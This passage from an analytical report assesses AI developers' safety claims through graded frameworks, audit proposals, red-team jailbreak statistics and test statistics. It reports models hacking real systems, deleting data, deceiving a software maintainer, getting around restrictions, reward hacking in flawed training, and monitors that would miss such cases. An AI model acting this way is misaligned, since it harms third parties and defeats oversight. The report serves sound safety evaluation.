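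The cases reveal much less about deepfakes, because the contractor requirements protect sensitive information in computer systems. They don't test whether an accounts clerk will pay a false invoice after a call from a cloned voice. A contractor could earn all 110 points without requiring the clerk to call back on a known number.

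## What AI developers say about their safeguards and what incidents showed

AI developers also assess their own defenses, but they have no common scale like the 110-point one defense contractors use. They make claims about their safeguards in system cards (which describe how a new model did in tests), risk reports and safety policies. Many of these claims are stated in a way that makes them hard to check later.

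### The form of the claims

Some developers' claims assess overall risk. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from the summer of 2025 "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That statement gives no probability, so "significant" might mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. A year without a catastrophe would be likely under either reading.

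Other claims describe what a safeguard is for without predicting how often it will work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added measures "designed to limit the risk" that people would use the model to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*. Anthropic also said the measures should make the model refuse only on a very narrow set of topics. Any customer can test that by asking harmless questions, but outsiders have much more trouble finding out how many dangerous requests get through.

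Developers also compare a new model with an older one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in tests of coding agents, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25% of the time, compared with 40 to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written the beginning of the model's output for it, so these rates may not match those in ordinary use. The improvement doesn't show that even 18% is low enough, and a more capable model might do more damage each time it fails.

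According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean nearly 100 cases daily. The figure also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed, the same problem as with the bank's mail filter.

Refusal rates can mislead when nobody knows what the model could do without its safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests. If it would give useful answers to 60% without safeguards, the safeguards block most of the useful answers. If it would do so for only 6%, the model mostly lacks the knowledge, and the same safeguards might fail badly on a more knowledgeable successor.

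*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a comparison from early 2025, found that few developers reported safety test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less often, while Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and reporting may have improved.

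### Grades for safety frameworks

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In December 2025, six researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each score with their reasoning and quotations from the framework.

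The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. That figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve judgments on each criterion tends to select overly generous ones (the optimizer's curse).

The graders wanted each framework to pair a level of danger with a level of protection. For example, if a model can break into a typical company's network, its developer might commit to releasing it only if filters block 99.9% of requests for such attacks. Outsiders could check a commitment like that. Instead, developers tended to promise to develop safeguards later, and they rarely said in advance what would prove a safeguard sufficient. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe"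 or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. A developer with such a policy can look at its test results before deciding what counts as good enough.

Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Omitted risks were the main source of error in the Reactor Safety Study, so this gap could matter more than its weight in the overall score suggests.

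Developers could answer the low scores in several ways. A company may do more or less than its public framework promises. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and the graders accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Scoring also involves judgment, and one of the graders, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the standard they based their criteria on. But these answers don't resolve the problem of vagueness, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a measurable threshold.

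Regulation may encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer "we will develop appropriate filters" to a promise with a specific figure, such as 99.9%. This is conjecture, but the graders did find that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

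### A proposal for outside audits

Even with better documents, developers would still be judging themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its data and how it makes safety decisions.

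Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company can provide. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models, and the second level, which requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

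The proposal faces some of the same difficulties as the Pentagon's program for contractors. There are too few qualified auditors, and training them quickly could lower their standards. A company that pays its own auditor may also get a more favorable result, so the proposal calls for a body that can discipline auditors and for research into other ways to pay them. Several people behind the proposal work at organizations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for audits.

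Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. Automatic expiry would address the Pentagon's complaint about assessments at a single point in time. But checking a company against its own policy reveals little if the policy never defines success, so the proposal also lets auditors choose their own measures and apply outside standards.

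In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he runs, now works with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. He also wants laws that require testing and audits.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises as simulations, and the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A setup error had left the connection open. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that a model had published. In another, a model downloaded a real company's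 user data and deleted records.

The incidents were failures of containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test. They are not evidence that Anthropic's filters against hacking fail, because the company had turned those filters off, as is standard in such exercises. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. Nobody had reliably checked that the environment was sealed, and no monitor could step in during a run. An audit of the whole organization might have found this gap, which a test of the model alone would probably have missed.

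In September, Anthropic (2026) also corrected its first account. Before the July disclosure, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set from runs with internet access. In August, staff collecting material for METR noticed the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's explanation had also been too confident. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had believed the real internet was part of the simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased toward the convenient interpretation and reckless about harm, and wrote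 that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". This nearly meets the standard for evidence of overrating set at the start of this report, except that Anthropic made both the claim and the correction.

The company's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the systems were real. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

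Anthropic then checked whether its other defenses would have stopped the three main incidents. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, would have blocked all three. New monitors that can interrupt a run also caught the behavior reliably, though one would expect that of monitors built after the incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the systems were simulated. This shows how layers can fail together, since the same error that led the model to attack would also have hidden the attack from the monitor.

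Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, contributed to the behavior. In April it froze changes to the exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed exercises in use for longer.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself. METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees will be allowed to share confidential information with it.

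### The false police tip

A less serious case took longer to discover. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it might have information about a case. The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked it as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

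Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that police said detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay they called "unacceptable". The published dates don't show how much of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so this defense also relied on an incomplete list. The police site's spam filter, presumably a much simpler defense, blocked the submission.

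Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other cases, some of which involved government websites. The company judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is probably fair for the tip, which went to a spam folder, but its impact was small partly because of a defense Anthropic did not control. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

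### An evaluator's own mistake

Outside evaluators can overrate their defenses too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July 2026 and described it a week later in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

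In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it concluded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on alert people.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so none of them escaped from its systems. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its staff also saw no need to forbid such behavior explicitly because the developers had trained the models to behave well, so AISI was relying on one of the safeguards whose limits it needed to know. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that any wording would work in every situation, according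 to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and raised an alarm. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behavior had started on July 25, and AISI had not been monitoring the exercise itself.

AISI treated the case as a serious incident rather than counting the maintainer's refusal as a success, as people often do with near misses. It tightened internet access and began checking past tests for similar behavior.

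### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

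The order and the dates are established, but they don't show that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. A government might restrict a model because of what it can do or who can use it, even if its safeguards work as the developer said. The model's return after 19 days doesn't show whether they had failed either, because Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards or officials may have decided that the existing ones were good enough. Counting the withdrawal as a case of overrating would require a measured failure to compare with Anthropic's claims.

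### A release that Anthropic held back

Developers don't always overrate their safeguards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Amodei tied the end of the pause to improvements in the company's filters against misuse. By giving up sales until the filters improved, Anthropic at least did not act as if they were already good enough.

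The pause is weaker evidence of good calibration, because nobody may ever learn how well the existing filters would have protected the new models. If they would have worked, Anthropic was underconfident in them. The pause also hurt Anthropic less than one might expect, since its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Anthropic separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition lets the company decide later what would satisfy it, which is the same weakness the SaferAI graders found in the frameworks.

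### Incident counts without a denominator

These incidents show that particular defenses failed, but not how often defenses fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times a failure could have happened. Incident lists rarely include that number, and when they do, the rate can vary enormously depending on which occasions are counted.

| Runs or transcripts examined | Runs with serious unauthorized actions | Rate |
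|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's runs of all seven models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, and the fourth involved one more. The wider search covered all kinds of training and testing, and in most of the transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. AISI's runs used a difficult exercise with open internet access, and some contained errors that made the task seem impossible. The definitions of an unauthorized action also differ. A company could not use any of the four rates to predict how often the models it buys will misbehave in ordinary office work.

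Lists of incidents also favor organizations that disclose little. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly, finds 30 and publishes them all. The other barely looks, finds five and publishes two. Judged by the published lists, the second developer would look 15 times safer. A developer that has published no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic takes up much of this section partly because it has published so much about its own failures. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents, including two, reported in August (OpenAI, 2026), in which outside testers found that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a test.

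Developers could make their incident counts more useful by also reporting how many runs they searched and what share of incidents the search finds. They could estimate that share by hiding 100 known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 75 of them, plus three incidents that weren't planted, the true number of unplanted incidents is probably closer to four.

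## Red-team results on AI developers' safeguards

Red teams know how many times they attacked, so they can calculate what share of their attacks succeeded, which a list of incidents doesn't allow. When they test an AI model, they look for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one method that works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. It is more dangerous than a single lucky success because an attacker can use it to ask one harmful question after another.

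### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute works with leading developers to test their safeguards, with its staff acting as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that the testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

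Some systems took much more work to break than others. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards with a method that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

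The direction of that change is more certain than its size. If each time comes from a single search, and the expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment, luck alone can make the times vary widely. The true ratio between the two models' average attack times could then be anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,000. AISI researcher Xander Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

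The improvement was also uneven. Davies reported that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some safeguards cover only one kind of request, so a developer that judged its safeguards by their results in biology could badly overrate them against other kinds of misuse. More capable models were not much better protected either. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much the developer invests in it.

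### A competition to attack AI agents

The security company Gray Swan AI organized that competition, which AISI hosted from March 8 to April 6, 2025. In 44 realistic scenarios, nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making illegal payments. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, more than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Every agent failed at least once in each of the four categories of forbidden behavior.

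About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet every agent failed, because each faced about 82,000 attempts on average. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. To have an even chance of withstanding all 82,000, an agent would need a failure rate per attempt of no more than about 1 in 118,000.

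Real attempts are not independent, because participants learn from their failures and reuse what works. An agent may also be almost immune to most attacks but weak against a few. With tens of thousands of attempts per agent, these complications hardly affect the result. They matter more to a company that expects only 50 attacks a year on its agent, since its risk depends on how skilled those attackers are.

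The Decoder also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, without explaining why it is so much higher than 3.4%. It may be an average of the rates for each scenario or model, rather than the rate for all attempts pooled together. For example, if 1% of 900 attempts succeed in one scenario and 25% of 100 attempts succeed in another, the pooled rate is 3.4% but the average of the two rates is 13%. A company using such a figure needs to know which kind of average it is.

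Academic research has a similar record: Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that published defenses had repeatedly failed when other researchers retested them.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

AISI doesn't name the models in its comparison, so buyers can't use its results to choose between them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, published a comparison in July 2026 that names the models it covers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

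The researchers tried each attack on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological and nuclear. To save money, they started with 8 requests per domain and dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then tried those that worked on at least half of these on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

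| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated) |

The expert designed only half as many attacks as random search did, so the counts understate how much expert guidance helped. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-designed attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert's attacks mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random ones, and they broke no additional model. Random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in biology, the best-defended domain.

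The dollar figures come from two different calculations. The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,000 is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak, counting near-copies as a single idea. By the second measure, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581, so Gemini is "under $300" only by the first measure. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is still at least 24-fold, and more than 100-fold in some domains.

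The two measures differ even on where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the cost in the cyber domain at $24, below the overall average. By the second measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. Both measures are calculated as if the attacker already had FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

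The counts are probably too low. An automated judge classified each answer as harmful or harmless, and FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If it always missed that share, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers. The checked sample contained no successful attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can't show how often the judge would miss those.

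FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards but require more resources. It describes passing its test as a minimum, not proof of security.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google uses several layers of protection and tests them extensively.

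Shah is right that the test is not comprehensive. Timm and colleagues judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help someone build a weapon. They also didn't measure whether Google would later notice an attacker and close the account. Shah's reply does less to explain why the same attacks failed against two competitors. Differences in severity could explain this only if most of Gemini's jailbreaks were trivial, but FAR.AI had experts review half of the requests to make sure they were clearly harmful. The experts disagreed about some chemistry and explosives requests, but Gemini also failed in the cyber domain, where they agreed.

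A ranking like this one also doesn't penalize models for refusing too much, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by also testing whether models answer harmless requests on the same subjects.

### Different results for the same models

Other testers had got past the safeguards of both models that FAR.AI could not break. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks by itself, and AISI often needed only hours to develop them. Kahn also reports that Amazon researchers got past Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards within days of its release, which led to the model's withdrawal in June.

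AISI had advantages that FAR.AI lacked. OpenAI gave AISI's testers privileged access that an ordinary attacker would not have, which probably saved them time. AISI's human experts could also change their approach as they learned, while FAR.AI set its attacks in advance. The safeguards may also have changed between the tests. OpenAI says it reproduced and addressed the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI tested the model the week after its release. Fable 5's safeguards may have changed during its withdrawal.

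The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI tested the model about two months after release, and its attacks did not break it.

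Spending more on automated searches does not necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At a dollar or two an hour, that would cost about $1 million, whereas FAR.AI's figures imply that it spent about $5,000 on random attacks against Gemini. Yet AISI's experts found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, and they expect further testing to find similar ones.

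Tests that count any harmful answer, not just universal jailbreaks, find more failures. In May 2026, GAO took less than half a day to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan bombings and attacks on the power grid, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the work as four covert tests in two scenarios. Four tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results fit the conclusion of GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system was immune to misuse. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with requests about biological weapons, and its success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web.

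### A base rate for safeguards

A developer about to release a model can use these results to estimate how likely its safeguards are to fail a test. It first needs a reference class, which is a set of earlier cases to compare with its own. The class could be leading developers' models that AISI's experts attacked, often with privileged access, for long enough to find a jailbreak that takes a day or so of work. The safeguards would fail if the experts found at least one universal jailbreak in at least one domain.

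The observed rate in this class is 100%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the next model is certain to fail. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to avoid that mistake. It starts from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then updates on the results. If s of n systems have failed, the chance that the next one fails is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. The formula gives 50% when there is no data, and the imaginary cases matter less as the record grows.

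AISI has not said how many systems it tested for jailbreaks. It had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, but it may have tested some only for their capabilities. The estimated chance of breaking the next system hardly depends on the number. If AISI tested 10 systems and broke all of them, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. With 20 systems it is 21/22, or 95%, and with 30 it is 31/32, or 97%.

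These estimates treat each system as a separate piece of evidence, but several may come from the same developer and share the same safeguards. If 20 systems provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the estimate falls to 6/7, or 86%. A developer could reasonably start from about 90% and adjust for anything that makes its model different.

The answer is much lower for an attacker with a smaller budget:

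| Attack | Models broken | Laplace estimate for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, biology only | 0 of 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, all five domains | 2 of 4 | 3/6, or 50% |
| AISI's experts, up to a day or so of work | All (assuming 20) | 21/22, or 95% |

The figures for FAR.AI are rough because they rest on four models, so the starting assumption of 50% still influences them a lot. The figures would have been the same if the random attacks had produced only one universal jailbreak each for Grok and Gemini, because the base rate counts broken models, regardless of how many jailbreaks worked on each.

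The time testers have matters as much as their money. Suppose that an expert has a constant chance of success per hour, and that half of all attempts to break a particular model succeed within 7 hours. A one-hour test would break that model only 9% of the time, an eight-hour test 55% of the time, and a 40-hour test 98% of the time. If experts typically broke the model in 10 minutes, even a one-hour test would succeed 98% of the time. So a developer's claim that its safeguards survived expert testing means little unless the developer also says how long the experts had.

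### Whether the 2025 rate still applies

Safeguards have changed since AISI's report. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards they tested came after more than a year of work on layered defenses. Anthropic introduced such defenses in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Many of the systems behind AISI's 100% figure therefore probably had weaker protection.

FAR.AI's results suggest that developers now belong in different reference classes, at least for cheap attacks. Counting the older models it tested, none of the four from Anthropic and OpenAI broke, while all three from Google and SpaceXAI did. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next model breaks at 1/6 (17%) for the first group and 4/5 (80%) for the second. Pooling all seven gives 4/9 (44%), which fits neither group. Sorting cases into groups after seeing the results can make any difference look cleaner than it is, but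 AISI had also found large differences between developers.

There is less evidence that models have become more likely to withstand skilled attackers with privileged access. In 2026, AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, despite safeguards that FAR.AI's attacks could not get past. These are only two cases, both from one developer, and outsiders can't count unpublished tests. Until someone reports that a leading model survived a long expert attack, a developer has little reason to put the chance of a break in this kind of test far below 90%. It could more plausibly claim that its safeguards would take longer to break.

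A longer search can still be very useful because it gives the developer more time to notice an attacker and close the account, and it may make the attack too difficult for people without much skill. AISI also points out that protecting the most capable models delays the time when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, which gives others longer to prepare.

### Whether developers overrated their safeguards

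These results show that many safeguards were weak, but that alone doesn't show that their developers overrated them. AISI and FAR.AI are independent of the developers and defined success clearly, but the evidence usually doesn't include a developer's pre-test claim that the result could contradict.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. That could be true even though AISI broke them in six hours, because the earlier ones may have been weaker. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it wrote that "there is no such thing as perfect security" and that people would find new jailbreaks. It also published AISI's findings in its system card. A company that expects its safeguards to fail has not overrated them in that respect, but it may still underestimate how soon they will fail or how much harm will follow.

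The evidence that Google and SpaceXAI overrated their defenses is also incomplete. FAR.AI says that defenses already in use at other companies would have stopped its attacks. But a developer may know that its safeguards are weaker than a competitor's and accept the risk. Shah's reply doesn't include a prediction that FAR.AI's results proved wrong.

Customers may instead be overrating the safeguards. A bank that buys an AI agent may hear that only 3.4% of attacks succeed and conclude that the agent is fairly safe, without asking how many attacks it will face. None of these tests measured what customers believed, so this is conjecture.

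Developers could settle the question for future models by publishing a forecast before each test. OpenAI might state the chance that AISI's experts, given a certain level of access, will find a universal jailbreak for hacking within 40 hours. If OpenAI said 20%, the base rate would give outsiders good reason to doubt the figure before the test began. A single result would not prove the forecast wrong, but if AISI broke nine of the next ten models that developers had rated at 20%, chance could not plausibly explain it.

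## What a clean test result can and cannot show

Some tests find no failures. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, for example, produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a result puts an upper limit on how often a defense fails, but it cannot show that the defense never fails. If the test is small, that limit is still high.

### The rule of three

Suppose a red team sends a bank 300 AI-written phishing emails and the filter stops them all. If the filter missed 1% of such emails, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a miss rate of about 1%, which would let through 10,000 of every million such emails.

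In general, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. The limit is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. Laplace's rule, from the previous section, puts the chance that the next email gets through at 1/302, or 0.3%.

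The Space Shuttle's early record could not support NASA's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure per flight. Under the rule, the 24 safe flights before Challenger put an upper limit of about 12% on that chance. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

FAR.AI's result of no successes in 1,000 random attacks gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. If each of the 100 million possible attacks was equally likely to be chosen, up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

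### How far a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur calculates how much more confident a developer should be after the test than before it, which an upper limit doesn't show. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer. One is that the rate is too high, and the other is that it is half as high and acceptable. Kaur chose half because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

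The next step is to work out how likely a clean result would be under each hypothesis and divide one by the other. This gives the likelihood ratio. For a test of n independent prompts:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − high rate) ÷ (1 − low rate)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model has the high rate are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favors the low rate.

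Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chance of a clean result is 59% at the high rate and 77% at the low one, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance of the high rate from 50% to 44%, so the clean result provides almost no evidence. But if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the high rate falls from 50% to 7%.

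| Rates compared | Chance of the high rate after a clean result | Chance of the high rate after one failure | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 50% | 67% | 460,514 |

The first two columns of percentages assume 520 prompts and a starting chance of 50%. In the top row, even one failure is good news, because a model with a 1% harm rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts. In the lower rows, one failure is bad news, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result. The two results are equally strong evidence when the high rate is about 0.13%. When the low rate is half the high one, this happens at a high rate of about 0.69 ÷ n, where n is the number of prompts, so a test ten times as large lowers that rate to 0.013%.

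The weak result at 0.1% depends little on using 0.05% as the alternative. Even if the alternative were a model that never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59, and the chance of the high rate would fall only to 37%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts a developer needs:

n = ln(target ratio) ÷ ln[(1 − high rate) ÷ (1 − low rate)]

For small rates, the number of prompts needed is roughly −ln(target ratio) divided by the difference between the two rates. For example, to reach a ratio of 0.1 in the second row, a developer needs about 2.3 ÷ 0.0005, or 4,600 prompts.

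The target should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The developer should release the model only if the odds of the high rate fall to 1 to 100, which requires a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the high rate is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

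Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most a developer can feasibly run, and argues that for rarer harms developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets. This limit is an assumption about budgets and may be too low for cheap automated tests. OpenAI has analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in the project described at the end of this section. A higher limit would let developers test for rarer harms, but some harms would still be too rare to test for this way, because the number of prompts needed grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer.

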